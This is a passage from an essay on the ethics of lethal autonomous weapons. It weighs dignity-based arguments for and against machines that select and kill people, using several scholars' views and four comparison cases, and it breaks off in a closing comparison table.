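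Lim (2019), in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity*, doubts that dignity depends only on what the victim experiences. In the film *The Truman Show*, producers humiliate a man by making his whole life a television programme, even though he doesn't know it and feels no humiliation. The law of war also requires armies to respect the bodies of the dead, who feel nothing. So being killed by a machine could wrong a fighter even if he never knows what killed him.

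### Killing as an arbitrary deprivation of life

Human rights treaties forbid states to take life arbitrarily, even in wartime. The International Court of Justice held in 1996 that humanitarian law determines which wartime killings are arbitrary. A killing that satisfies the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions would therefore not normally violate the right to life, and killing the fighter satisfies all three.

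Heyns answered that humanitarian law contains a further, implicit rule that a human being must make the decision to use lethal force, and nobody may hand that decision to an automated process. He credited this idea to Peter Asaro in his 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council. Heyns later argued that people have no authority to kill without applying their minds, and they cannot delegate an authority they do not have. If so, a killing without a human decision is arbitrary even when the victim is a lawful target.

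Heyns compared killings by autonomous weapons with mandatory death sentences. Many lawyers think these sentences violate the right to life because judges must sentence everyone who meets certain criteria to death and cannot consider whether a particular person should die. Whoever writes a target profile also decides in advance, and in the abstract, that anyone who fits it may be killed.

This comparison is weaker than it looks. A judge has to consider the individual because a sentence should fit what he did and how much he was to blame, but a soldier in war may be a lawful target without being to blame for anything. Heyns himself noted that commanders may attack people as members of a category and need not show that each poses an immediate threat. Soldiers in an ambush can lawfully fire on an enemy patrol without asking whether each member deserves to die. The argument about delegation depends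 on the implicit rule, which no treaty states, and anyone who denies that the law contains this rule will also deny that the killing is arbitrary.

A right to dignity might protect a fighter even if the right to life does not. Defense One's *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?* (2015) suggests that dignity is more basic, because people can forfeit the right to life more easily. Heyns agreed that a soldier who loses his legal protection from attack keeps his other rights. But international law protects dignity unevenly. The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights makes it an explicit right, and the commission that oversees the charter interprets the right to life as a right to a "dignified life". The European Convention on Human Rights contains no explicit right to dignity, and the main global treaty on civil and political rights mentions dignity only in passing. The Geneva Conventions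 prohibit outrages upon personal dignity, but mainly to protect prisoners and others who are out of the fight. A lawyer invoking dignity for an active fighter therefore has to rely heavily on the moral argument.

### The mere-object argument

The Kantian argument is the strongest of these, because it covers fighters as well as civilians and does not depend on what the victim feels. Its premises are:

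1. It is wrong to treat a person as a mere object, even in war.
2. An army that uses a weapon to select people by target profile treats those people as mere objects.
3. So it is wrong to kill people in this way, even if they are lawful targets and the weapon is accurate.

The premise about target profiles refers to the army because a drone, like a falling rock, cannot disrespect anyone. The premise also gives a reason to think the killing is disrespectful. Lim criticises a shorter version of the argument for assuming that anyone killed by an autonomous weapon is killed disrespectfully, which is the point in dispute.

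A German case suggests how someone can deliberately kill a person without treating him as a mere object. In 2006 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner, partly because this would violate the dignity of the innocent people on board. Heyns cited the decision because the legislators had decided in advance, about a hypothetical case, that a category of people could die. But the court saw no violation if only the hijackers were on board. Shooting them down would hold them to the consequences of their own decision, and so would treat them as people who make decisions. By the same reasoning, killing a fighter can be compatible with his dignity if it is a response to his taking up arms.

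A target profile can respond to that choice, but only through a sign of it. Suppose the drone attacks anyone with the outline of a man carrying a rifle, and the commander chose this profile because everyone who carries a rifle in the area is a fighter. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (Rosert and Sauer, 2019) objects that the victim becomes a "data point" for machinery that has no conception of what it means to take a human life. But the operator in the direct case also works from data, since he sees a shape on a screen and takes it for a fighter. Unlike the drone, he can ask whether the shape really indicates a fighter in this case. This matters a great deal to the farmer, but it doesn't help the fighter, because the profile identified him correctly.

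When a weapon selects a fighter by target profile, the commander has thought about fighters in general but not about him in particular. Such selection therefore treats him as a mere object only if respect requires someone to have considered him individually.

The mine does worse, because a person's weight shows nothing about what he has chosen to do. *Killed by Robot or Human* (Perišić, 2025) reports that Johnson and Axinn and the legal scholar Thompson Chengeta compare autonomous weapons to mousetraps, which kill whatever has certain characteristics and behaves in a certain way. That comparison fits the mine better than the drone. The soldiers who laid the mine might reply that they meant it for fighters and knew that nobody else used the track. The drone's commander could say the same, with better grounds because of the drone's profile. So either this reply is enough to respect the man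 in both cases, or using either weapon fails to respect him.

Heyns did not demand a separate judgement about every victim. He thought people might keep meaningful control over a weapon that entered a building and killed one enemy commander they had identified, if it struck soon after they released it. He also wrote that human deliberation must occur somewhere in the process that leads to an attack, though not necessarily before each use of force. By that standard, the commander in the delegated case might deliberate enough if he thinks hard about the area, the hour and the target profile. Heyns could reply that an hour is too long or the area too large, but he would then be objecting to how much control the commander has, rather than to the use of a target profile in itself.

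### Artillery, missiles and mines

Suppose the same fighter is in a trench, and an artillery crew ten kilometres away shells it and kills him. Nobody in the crew has seen him or knows exactly how many soldiers are there. If the drone attack violates his dignity because nobody considered him in particular, the shelling seems to violate it too.

Most critics of the dignity argument object, in some form, that being killed by an autonomous weapon is no worse than being killed by other means. Pop asks what sets autonomous weapons apart from long-distance missiles, piloted drones and air strikes. If human dignity comes from our ability to make our own choices, then any weapon that kills us takes that ability away. Michael Horowitz, whom Lim quotes, asks why a machine that kills instantly with a shot to the head is worse than "being bludgeoned, lit on fire, or killed by a cruise missile strike".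 In *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (The Strategy Bridge, 2018), the military ethicist Deane-Peter Baker mentions this objection without pursuing it, and says he has yet to see a convincing account of how autonomous weapons would violate dignity. Heller argues that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an ideal soldier who, unlike real soldiers, sees accurately, reasons calmly and never gives in to fear or anger.

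A defender of the argument can answer that the older weapons violate dignity too. Sharkey points out that some people think all killing in war violates dignity, while others condemn any weapon that causes extreme suffering or humiliation, including chemical and nuclear weapons. She also tries applying the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of ten capabilities that a life worthy of human dignity requires. Autonomous weapons would damage at least four of these, including freedom of movement and an emotional life not blighted by fear, and a bombing campaign would damage the same four.

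For mines, this answer is easy to accept, because most states have already renounced anti-personnel mines. In his report to the UN Human Rights Council, Heyns even claimed that one reason for banning mines was that machines lack morality and mortality and so should not have power over human life. This account of the ban is doubtful, because according to Rosert and Sauer, campaigners won it by presenting mines as weapons that cannot distinguish a soldier from an innocent civilian. In 2017 Heyns himself defended the ban differently, saying that a particular mine might comply with the law but that the risk of misuse was too high.

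If killing people whom nobody has individually considered violates their dignity, the objection also applies to artillery, and an army that gave up every weapon that kills this way would have few left. Baker warns that basing the ethics of war on very high ideals almost always ends in pacifism. A pacifist can accept this, but anyone who wants to keep artillery and ban autonomous weapons on grounds of dignity has to find a relevant difference between them.

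One difference is that an artillery crew chooses a place rather than a person, so the fighter dies because he is in the trench. On the farm track, he dies because a machine selects him when his features match a description. Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz have called this "computational objectification", because the system turns a human being into something that software can process and act on. The distinction also explains why the mine is in the same category as the drone. Soldiers choose where to lay it, but anything heavy enough can then set it off.

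This is a real difference, but why is it worse to pick a man out by his features than to kill him without noticing him at all? Suppose police search every passenger at one railway station, and at another search only those whom software picks out by their appearance. Many people would find the software more insulting, although the officers at the first station pay no more attention to anyone as an individual. But much of their objection would be that the software makes mistakes and singles out some groups more than others. The fighter has no such complaint, because the software correctly identified him as a fighter.

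The artillery crew know there are people in the trench, while the commander in the delegated case does not know whether anyone will come along the track. This may be why the drone seems colder. However, a commander could also send the drone to a trench he knows is full of soldiers, and gunners sometimes shell a road at night in case someone is using it. The objection is stronger the less an attacker knows about who is there, and what the attacker knows does not always depend on whether the weapon is autonomous.

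### What the choice of weapon expresses

Some critics think the insult lies in the decision to send a machine. Heyns's 2013 report invoked the image of autonomous weapons as "some kind of mechanized pesticide". Leonard Kahn's *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* (2022) gives the example of a university that buys a derelict building full of vermin carrying a lethal disease. Most people would be happy to send in an autonomous robot to kill the vermin. Many of the same people would balk at sending one to kill human beings, even if it chose its targets as accurately as a person, because that seems to put the enemy on a level with vermin.

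Haiden (2025), in *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, an essay shortlisted for the Berggruen Prize, suggests that critics of autonomous weapons are really objecting to the killing of conscious beings by machines that have no experiences. An advanced machine might think, give great weight to human life, and accept its own destruction to save someone. Without experiences, though, it could calculate the value of a life but could not appreciate that the victim has a point of view of his own. An arrow has no experiences either, so to condemn the drone and not the arrow, critics must add that the drone decides to kill, which Wood and Rebera deny.

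Haiden concludes that nobody has yet shown that killing people with autonomous weapons must violate their dignity. He compares it to a newspaper sending a critic with no appreciation of music to review a pianist. The newspaper seems to have slighted the pianist, even if the critic writes a diligent review. But he might be glad she came if she has many readers and helps his career. Similarly, one commander may use a drone because he thinks of the enemy as pests, and another because he expects it to spare civilians.

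A defender could reply that some acts are insulting whatever the motive. Soldiers who throw enemy bodies into a rubbish pit insult them even if they only want to save time. But the insult depends on a widely shared understanding of what such treatment means. If people get used to robots, as Simpson and Müller expect, sending one may no longer express contempt. Until then, a commander who knows that the enemy's families will see a drone attack as extermination has some reason to avoid it.

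### Acting as a responsible soldier would

Leonard Kahn opposes a complete ban on autonomous weapons. He proposes that an action in a just war shows basic respect for human dignity if it is militarily necessary, distinguishes combatants from non-combatants, does not target non-combatants and keeps any incidental harm to them to a minimum. An autonomous weapon meets this standard if it acts as a responsible combatant would, however it works internally. An accurate drone that kills a fighter meets the standard, but a mine that kills him does not, because it would have exploded under a farmer too.

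Kahn bases the rule of distinction on people's ability to govern their own lives. Civilians have chosen not to fight, which leaves them defenceless, and an attacker who doesn't distinguish them from soldiers ignores that choice. This plausibly explains how an indiscriminate attack violates the farmer's dignity. It answers Heyns less fully, because it concerns what the weapon does, and Heyns thought that how the decision was made also mattered.

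Kahn also argues that even if sending an autonomous weapon expresses contempt for the fighters it kills, failing to protect civilians is a more serious wrong. He distinguishes basic dignity, which torture, rape and slavery violate because they damage a person's ability to live a self-directed life, from non-basic dignity, which less serious wrongs violate. On his view, failing to protect civilians violates basic dignity and contempt for fighters violates non-basic dignity, so an army that cannot avoid both should protect basic dignity first.

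Kahn imagines an officer in a just war who has to capture a vital position. The only soldiers available would probably attack civilians, but the officer also has advanced autonomous weapons that would be far less likely to do so. Kahn argues that the officer may use the weapons, and must use them if taking the position would also prevent large-scale assaults on the dignity of civilians. In another version, the officer also has well-behaved soldiers, but the weapons are even better at telling civilians from fighters. Kahn thinks that dignity still requires the officer to use the weapons, unless something else counts against them.

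The example with the badly behaved soldiers is convincing, because an insult to enemy fighters is a smaller wrong than an attack on civilians. The example with the well-behaved soldiers is less convincing, because Kahn gives basic dignity almost absolute priority. Suppose soldiers would wrongly kill 2 civilians in every 1,000 engagements and drones would kill 1.9. The drones would save a tenth of a life on average, while perhaps 1,000 fighters died in a way that expressed contempt for them. That priority would still favour the drones. Someone who takes the contempt seriously could reject the drones in this case and still accept them if they saved fifty civilians.

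### Whether campaigners should put dignity first

Campaigners have mostly warned that autonomous weapons cannot tell civilians from combatants, because similar warnings worked against landmines and cluster bombs. Rosert and Sauer want them to put dignity first. Engineers may one day build weapons that can tell the two apart, and the warning also suggests that it is acceptable for machines to kill any number of combatants. The argument from dignity has neither weakness, and Rosert and Sauer regret that none of the ten guiding principles in the Geneva experts' 2018 report mentioned it.

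Defenders of the dignity argument reply to the charge of vagueness that the law of war already relies on vague concepts, such as proportionality and unnecessary suffering. This only partly answers the charge, because people disagree about even the central case for dignity, an accurate drone that kills a lawful target. Lawyers disagree about hard cases of proportionality, but they agree about many clear ones, such as destroying a crowded hospital to kill a single sniper. Pop's more serious complaint is that nobody has shown how a ban follows from any particular account of dignity. She would leave the word out of the debate until people agree on its meaning and spell out their assumptions.

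Another common objection is that the victim is dead whether a human or a machine killed him. Rosert and Sauer answer that a person has a right to recognition as a human being even in death. They think the difference matters even more to the attacking society, which may lose touch with humanitarian norms if none of its soldiers carries the burden of killing. This second concern would remain even if the victim had no complaint.

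Rosert and Sauer also cite polls in which 55% of Americans opposed autonomous weapons and 71% of Germans opposed handing control of weapons in war to AI. They think these reactions are mostly visceral and that an appeal to dignity would draw on them. This is evidence about what persuades people, not about whether the weapons violate anyone's dignity.

Sharkey accepts that the word "dignity" has some value for campaigners but shows that a promise to respect it can commit people to very little. When scientists called for a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, over its work on weapons, its president promised to do no research "counter to human dignity", including on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. Sharkey points out that this left unclear whether the university would give up all military research or only some of it. She concludes that autonomous weapons do compromise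 human dignity, but that other weapons and technologies do too, so the case against autonomous weapons should not rest on dignity alone. She is most convinced by the argument that machines lack the understanding to tell civilians from combatants. Campaigners who rely on that argument have to defend it again whenever the machines improve, which Rosert and Sauer want to avoid.

Baker expects armies to prefer weapons that can work either autonomously or by remote control, which would make violations of dignity hard to identify. When one of these weapons kills someone, outsiders will not know which mode it was in, or therefore whether it violated the victim's dignity. Baker admits that a hidden violation is still a violation, as when nobody notices a peeping Tom, but he finds it an awkward basis for regulating war, where most rules aim to reduce physical harm. Records from the weapon could show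 which mode it was in, but only if the army kept them and let someone else see them.

Baker also wonders whether dignity is too Western and individualistic to support a worldwide rule. He notes that China's written submissions to the Geneva experts raised nearly all the objections on an ICRC list, but not the one about dignity. Heyns's use of the African Charter is some evidence against this worry, though Sharkey points out that societies draw different conclusions from dignity.

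Perišić sees merit on both sides and hopes that meaningful human control can bring them together. She notes that most authors who reject the dignity argument do not deny that autonomous weapons can violate dignity, but doubt that this justifies a complete ban. She proposes that a person should always be able to approve or reject a target, even when a machine has selected it. This would not change the missile, the fighter's injuries or the result. It could protect his dignity only if the wrong done to him was that no person had decided to kill him.

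## Whether the decision to kill must be a human one

If an accurate drone wrongs the fighter because no person decided to kill him, then attackers owe even a lawful target a human decision. Philosophers and lawyers have given several reasons to think they do, most of which are about what entitles anyone to kill in war. The most recent reason is about mercy, since someone who may lawfully kill a man can also let him live.

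### The duty not to delegate

Asaro argued in 2012 that law is more than a set of rules for reaching verdicts. His argument has four steps:

1. A killing can be just only if a person has used human judgement to apply the law to the case.
2. Such judgement includes asking whether a rule fits the circumstances, and whoever is subject to the rule should be able to put that question to someone who can understand it.
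3. A machine can apply a rule but cannot ask whether the rule fits.
4. So nobody may leave the decision to a machine. In Asaro's words, "Justice itself cannot be delegated to automated processes."

This applies better to a courtroom than to a battlefield. A defendant can tell a judge why the usual rule should not apply to him, but even in the direct case, the fighter on the farm track has no chance to explain himself to the operator. Surrender is the closest thing to an appeal in war, and Heller thinks recognising it takes little more than recognising objects, such as raised hands or a white flag.

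Heyns argued from the gravity of killing that a machine, "bloodless and without morality or mortality", cannot do justice to the decision to use force, so a human being must "decide afresh" each time. Elsewhere he set a weaker requirement and accepted that people might deliberate at an earlier stage of an attack.

Heller, like Wood and Rebera, denies that the weapon decides anything. When it kills, the people who set its targeting rules have decided to kill. He adds that militaries have long attacked targets that nobody picked out individually. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, can home in on any submarine within range. During the Cold War, the CAPTOR mine lay in deep water and fired a torpedo at any submarine that sounded Soviet. Soldiers also fire at places where they merely suspect an enemy, to make him move or shoot back.

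Schwarz and Renic, in a commentary on Heller's article, doubt that programming a weapon is the same as deciding to kill at the moment of attack. A soldier who fires at a suspected position may not know whom he will hit, but he understands what it means to kill a person and can take responsibility for it. They also think torpedoes and mines are poor comparisons for weapons that will use AI to identify many more kinds of target with much more autonomy.

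But the commander in the delegated case also understands what killing means. He differs from the soldier in that he does not know what is happening when the weapon fires. The demand for a fresh decision therefore makes most sense as a demand to limit how long and where the weapon can operate. Such limits are a matter of degree, and it would be hard to object on this ground to a drone that searched a single trench for two minutes.

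### Killing for the right reasons

Christian writers on just war have cared about soldiers' motives since Augustine. In 2015 Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser applied this concern to autonomous weapons to argue against them. They held that soldiers should kill for the right reasons, for example because the enemy is a combatant and stopping him serves a just cause, and not out of hatred or for pleasure. Acting for a reason requires beliefs and desires, which probably require consciousness. If machines have none of these, they cannot kill for the right reasons.

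Purves and Jenkins later acknowledged a difficulty with this objection in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, a paper written with the military ethicist Michael Skerker. They wrote that the objection "cuts both ways", because a machine that cannot act for the right reasons cannot act for the wrong ones either. If the operator in the direct case hates the fighter's religion and is glad of an excuse to kill him, and motives matter so much, the drone might be an improvement. And if most soldiers killed from evil motives, a concern for motives would favour replacing them all with machines.

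The argument also assumes that the machine's reasons are the ones that count. If the drone is only the commander's tool, we should ask why the commander launched it, and he may have had excellent reasons.

### A relation between enemies

Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, returned to Nagel's idea that whatever we intentionally do to an enemy must be aimed at him as a subject. Sparrow takes this to require a relation between two people, in which the attacker acknowledges what makes the other a legitimate target. A robot that is not a moral agent cannot acknowledge this, so if it does the killing, no person stands in this relation to the victim, and the army has failed to respect his humanity.

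Sparrow admits that the strongest form of this argument works only if the robot itself does the killing. If we instead think of the robot as a tool an officer uses to try to kill people she has not identified, Sparrow sees no reason why she could not have the right relation to them.

Which description is better depends on the weapon. Sparrow has in mind systems so complex that, even when they work perfectly, people cannot be sure whom they will attack or why. We might struggle to explain what such a system did without attributing reasons to it. The drone in the delegated case is closer to artillery, and it is more natural to say that the commander kills with it.

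If the robot is only a tool, Sparrow appeals to convention. He argues that the meaning of an attack depends partly on how people understand it, and he thinks most people understand an attack by robots as contempt. Skerker and colleagues object that weapons widely regarded as evil in themselves, such as poison gas and napalm, cause gratuitous suffering, which an autonomous weapon need not do. They also suggest that Sparrow misses Nagel's main point, which was that armies should attack people for something they chose to do, such as becoming combatants, and not for their ethnicity or for being in the wrong place. A sufficiently discriminating machine could meet that standard.

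The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* argues more briefly that if it is wrong to treat people as mere means, it seems wrong to let a mere means decide how to treat them. But the rule against treating people as tools does not determine what we may use tools for. The argument again depends on the premise that the machine decides, not the person who sent it.

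### What combatants may expect of each other

Skerker and colleagues try to explain why killing by a machine would wrong a combatant even if the machine made no mistakes. They start from the question of why soldiers may kill one another at all:

1. Soldiers may kill enemy combatants without wronging them only because combatants on each side have ceded to the other side their right not to be attacked.
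2. People can cede such a right only to someone who can have duties.
3. A machine cannot have duties, because it cannot appreciate the value of a human life.
4. A commander may not pass on his permission to kill to something that could not have received it from the enemy.
5. So a commander who has a machine kill a combatant wrongs him, even though the combatant is a lawful target.

Although nobody formally agrees to the exchange in the first premise, Skerker and colleagues think soldiers accept it when they take up their role. They reason that everyone has a duty to support just institutions, including foreign armies that protect foreign citizens. They defend the third premise by arguing that we appreciate the value of other people's lives by knowing that we will die and caring about our own plans. On this view, a machine could follow every moral rule without understanding any of them as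 moral.

They illustrate the fourth premise with civilian examples. A client lets her accountant see her financial records, but the accountant may not send them to another firm. An executive may not hand a business negotiation over to his seven-year-old daughter. Likewise, they argue, an army would wrong its enemies by sending trained dogs, children or sadistic sociopaths to kill them.

The comparison with sociopaths oddly implies that whether a killing violates the fighter's rights could depend on the psychology of the soldier who shot him, even if every soldier in the unit would have fired at the same moment. Many philosophers also reject the first premise, because they think soldiers who fight for an unjust cause have no right to kill anyone. Skerker and colleagues aim to explain why people who accept the traditional view find killing by robots so objectionable, not to persuade these critics.

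They also consider a dilemma. If the machine is simple, it is only a tool, and the commander does the killing. If it is sophisticated enough to follow the moral rules of war, it must be a moral agent, and combatants could cede their rights to it. They accept that a simple machine is only a tool, but deny that a sophisticated one must be a moral agent. A soldier can break the rules because he mistakes a camera for a gun, reacts too slowly, or weighs the moral considerations badly. A machine with no moral judgement could still follow the rules as well as a soldier does by avoiding enough errors of perception and speed.

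But if simple machines are only tools, as this answer holds, the argument does not cover a drone that matches outlines. The fighter in the delegated case could complain only if the drone were far more capable than that.

Even with sophisticated machines, it is not obvious what soldiers would agree to. A soldier might fear that frightened enemies would shoot him as he tried to surrender, but expect a good machine to hold its fire. He could then reasonably prefer rules that let enemy commanders attack him with such machines. Skerker and colleagues would answer that when a sophisticated machine picks the target, the commander no longer counts as the one targeting him. So this argument, like Sparrow's, depends on who does the killing.

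### The freedom to refrain

While George Orwell was fighting in the Spanish Civil War, an enemy soldier jumped out of a trench and ran along the top of it, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell didn't shoot, partly because he was a poor shot and the man was moving, but also because of the trousers. He had come to Spain to shoot fascists, but he wrote that a man holding up his trousers is "visibly a fellow-creature".

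Michael Walzer retells this story in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), along with others about soldiers who were reluctant to shoot an enemy who was bathing, smoking or enjoying the sun. The clearest case is the naked bather, who is unarmed and threatens nobody at that moment. He has not surrendered and is not wounded, so the law allows a sniper to kill him, and in ten minutes he may be back in uniform with a rifle. If the sniper holds fire, he gives up a military advantage for a man who had no right to be spared. Walzer nonetheless thinks that such refusals are central to the rules of war, because the sniper has recognised someone whose life is worth as much as his own.

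Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, build two arguments on these stories. They assume that autonomous weapons may one day follow the law as well as people do, or better. The first argument concerns the structure of the law:

1. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them.
2. People often use less force than the law permits, and this restraint is part of what makes war more humane.
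3. An autonomous weapon would attack every lawful target it found.
4. So even a weapon that never broke a rule could undermine the law's humanitarian purpose.

In *Autonomous weapons and the significance of choosing not to use force*, Shany and Shereshevsky describe the law as an upper limit on the harm armies may do. Armies that act lawfully usually do less harm than the law allows. People may hold back out of compassion, in the hope of an easier peace, or for no clear reason.

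Suppose a valley holds 500 enemy fighters who are all lawful targets. Soldiers would kill 400 of them and let the rest go, but would also kill 30 civilians unlawfully. Drones would kill all 500 fighters and only 5 civilians. The drones have a much better legal record, yet they kill 505 people where the soldiers would have killed 430. Someone who cares only about civilians should prefer the drones, but the choice is harder for anyone who also counts the lives of fighters. The law does not settle it, because it allows both sides to spare as many fighters as they like.

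A critic could object that a freedom to hold back does not imply a duty to preserve that freedom. Drivers may go slower than the speed limit, but this does not prohibit them from setting cruise control at the limit. Shany and Shereshevsky must therefore also claim that the law's drafters relied on human restraint. This is plausible, since the drafters could assume that a person would be present at most attacks, but it is a claim about the law's purpose, not about any of its rules.

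Their second argument is that living with dignity partly means having the sense that our fate is not fixed in advance and that human choices can still change it. They cite the philosopher Joseph Raz, who described an autonomous person as part author of his own life. Once a machine replaces the soldier, neither the person who launches it nor the person it attacks can reasonably believe that the attack might end without a death. A human attacker might still decide not to kill, even on a whim.

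Because a whim is enough, this argument differs from the common one that machines lack compassion, and Shany and Shereshevsky do not have to show that soldiers are usually kind. But they overstate how fixed the outcome is. When the commander launches the drone in the delegated case, the rule for attacking the fighter if he comes along the track is fixed, but nobody knows whether he will come, and he might hide or turn back. The fighter also doesn't have much hope of mercy in the direct case. He doesn't know that an operator is watching him, so he can't plead with the operator or count on the operator's kindness.

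The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus made a similar argument earlier, without resting it on dignity. He argues that human agency at the moment of attack includes the ability not to shoot, even under orders. A robot cannot take pity on the man in front of it and put down its gun. In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* (2022), Leveringhaus considers three challenges to his view.

One objection is that combatants have no right to be spared. Leveringhaus answers that morality involves more than rights, and that even a permissible killing is rarely desirable. Another is that bomber crews high above their targets have little chance to change their minds about individual people. He replies that they must still decide to release the bombs. He accepts that if they or the supervisors of a weapon have hardly any real chance to hold back, existing weapons are more troubling than we usually think. The last objection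 is that if sparing the enemy is not a duty, saving more lives could outweigh it. Leveringhaus agrees. He thinks the loss of human agency raises the standard that autonomous weapons must meet, but he does not think it rules them out.

Shany and Shereshevsky reach a similar conclusion, although they do appeal to dignity. A large reduction in the suffering in war could justify using autonomous weapons. The disagreement with defenders of the weapons is then partly about how large the benefit has to be. Saving one civilian in a long campaign might not make up for the loss of choice, but saving thousands probably would.

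They think the freedom to refrain could also support a legal requirement of human control. In 2019 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, wrote that weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" raised difficult questions about the right to life. It said states should not put such weapons into operation unless their use had been shown to conform with that right. Shany and Heyns were both members of the committee at the time. Humanitarian law does not address whether a person must control each attack, and Shany and Shereshevsky argue that human rights law can fill that gap, as some scholars think it does for privacy in wartime.

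States may not accept this. Important states and lawyers rejected the ICRC's 2009 attempt to derive from general principles a duty to use the least harmful means against lawful targets, including capture where possible. Shany and Shereshevsky would prefer a new treaty rule and acknowledge that the committee raised questions without answering them.

### The dignity of the people who use the weapon

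Heyns thought that the people in whose name a machine kills also lose some of their dignity, because they no longer act as responsible moral agents. If dignity comes from the capacity for moral choice, as Kant thought, a society that leaves its gravest decisions to machines no longer uses that capacity to make them. Shany and Shereshevsky make the related claim that soldiers need some freedom of choice to preserve their humanity in battle.

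This could be true even if the fighter had no complaint. But it is easier to apply to a soldier than to a whole society. Citizens rarely decide whether a particular enemy should die. They elect a government that commands an army, and they can vote just as responsibly or irresponsibly if the army uses drones. The commander who delegates the decision to kill also remains a moral agent when he decides whether to launch.

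Heller doubts that pulling the trigger reliably makes people take killing seriously. He cites a drone pilot who compared the work to a video game and said it could get "a little bloodthirsty". Several studies have found lower rates of post-traumatic stress among drone pilots than among soldiers in close combat. Heller suggests that someone who programs or launches an autonomous weapon might also feel the burden of killing. But trauma is a poor measure of moral seriousness, since a careful pilot may be untroubled because she refused every doubtful strike.

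Keeping soldiers in danger for the sake of their dignity would also be hard to justify to them. Strawser, who helped devise the argument about right reasons, argues that it is wrong to order people to take unnecessary lethal risks. An army can avoid this problem by having its operators decide from a safe distance, as in the direct case, but only if they can communicate with the weapon.

### Real soldiers and imagined machines

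Heller's main reply to all these arguments, as to the argument about dignity, is that they compare machines with an ideal soldier. Real soldiers see what they expect to see and are too confident in their first impressions. Compassion cannot prevent a mistake that a soldier does not know he is making, and Heller cites an estimate that misidentification caused 70% of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq. To show that cruelty is common too, he cites a monitoring project that listed 20 conflicts in which people were deliberately killing more than 1,000 civilians a year.

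He is also sceptical about mercy towards enemy fighters. In another of Walzer's stories, British soldiers at Anzio in Italy during the Second World War saw a German enjoying the spring weather, unaware that he was exposed. They argued about whether to kill him and then scared him away. Their sergeant told them they should have shot him, because he would now tell his friends where their trenches were. Heller adds that the German may have gone on to kill prisoners or murder Jews. And if enough soldiers refused to fight, their side would lose, which would be bad if it was resisting an aggressor.

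This shows that mercy can have terrible consequences, but not that it usually does. The spared soldier might instead have surrendered a week later, and the men who spared him had no way to know. Leveringhaus defends the freedom to show mercy, not a policy of always showing it, and he accepts that pity is sometimes out of place, for instance towards a militia about to commit a massacre.

Heller also argues that mercy is too rare to matter much, citing estimates that about 90% of soldiers in the Vietnam War fired at the enemy. But this figure does not measure how often soldiers spared someone, because a soldier who fired in one battle may have held back in the next, and one who never fired may have been too scared to move.

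Schwarz and Renic deny that critics of autonomous weapons have to idealise soldiers. In their view, the law of war was written by and for people who make mistakes, and it presupposes that someone understands what a violent death is. They accuse Heller of the opposite error of comparing real soldiers with imagined machines. For example, he was optimistic that machines could tell real guns from fake ones, and cited a figure of nearly 95% from a company's promotional video. The product was for spotting concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls and hotels.

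Heller, in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, agrees that companies exaggerate and that nobody knows how good the machines will become, but says his argument does not depend on this. He argues that an army should use an autonomous weapon only where the weapon can follow the law at least as well as soldiers would, and that the army must prove that it can. Autonomous weapons might meet this standard soon at sea or in the air, but perhaps never in crowded cities. If they do meet it, he asks, what is the moral objection to using them? If the machines turn out to be worse than soldiers, he promises to join the campaign against them.

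That is a fair challenge to anyone who objects only that machines will make more mistakes, but it doesn't answer Shany and Shereshevsky, who already assume that the machines will follow the law better. Heller says he judges weapons by their consequences, but he mostly measures those consequences by compliance with the law. In the valley example, the drones comply better and kill more people. Heller admits that the law authorises as much violence as it restrains, so he too needs to count the deaths of fighters whom soldiers would have spared. He could reply that killing them might end the war sooner, but he would have to show that in each case.

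### Whether restraint can come before the attack

An autonomous weapon need not attack every lawful target. Engineers could program it to spare anyone who was bathing, asleep or carrying a wounded comrade, or to stop after a certain number of attacks. Some roboticists already propose building the basic rules of war into weapons so that a commander could not override those rules alone, and rules of mercy could be built in the same way.

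Shany and Shereshevsky accept that programmed restraint would weaken their case, but they see few signs that states plan to develop it. They also worry that a machine that imitated human restraint might also imitate human fear and revenge. That risk arises only if engineers train the machine to copy soldiers, not if they program it with a short list of people to spare.

A drone that spared one lawful target in ten at random would save lives, and nobody could predict whether a particular man would live. Few people would think this drone as good as a merciful soldier, though it would be if all that mattered were that some people survive and that the outcome stays open. In Orwell's story, people value the fact that he saw something about the man and responded to it. Shany and Shereshevsky say that a whim is enough, but their argument is more convincing if the choice has to be a response to another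 person.

A commander can respond to people in general before he launches a drone, by deciding not to launch it, shortening the search, or keeping it away from places where enemy soldiers rest. These are real choices to refrain from killing, and they may save more lives than an operator's occasional decision not to fire. But the commander can spare only the kinds of people he thought of beforehand.

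Suppose the fighter is sitting beside the farm track, bathing his feet in a ditch, with his rifle out of reach. In the direct case, the operator can see this and decide to spare him. In the delegated case, the drone will spare him only if somebody foresaw this kind of situation. In the mine case, he is safe until he walks on, and then nothing about him can affect whether he is spared.

The approval case is harder to judge. Shany and Shereshevsky think an operator who approves targets still has a choice, and that even a constrained choice may be enough for dignity, although it might fall short of meaningful human control. An operator who had 20 seconds to look at a name and a score would be free to refuse, but he would not know that the man was bathing his feet, which might have made him want to refuse.

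## Whether human involvement secures dignity, and at what cost

The dignity arguments set very different standards. Some require only that a person decided, at some stage, to use lethal force. Others require that someone judged the particular man targeted, or was free to let him live. The four cases, in the version where the man on the farm track is a fighter, show how much the choice of standard matters.

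### The fighter's death under each standard

The table assumes that the operator in the approval case sees little more than a name and a score.

| What respect for the fighter requires | Direct case | Approval case | Delegated case | Mine case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person decides on lethal force at some stage (Heyns's weaker requirement) | Passes | Passes | Passes, if the commander thought about the area, hour and profile | Passes, if the officer thought about the site |
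| A person judges this man before he dies (Heyns's stronger requirement) | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
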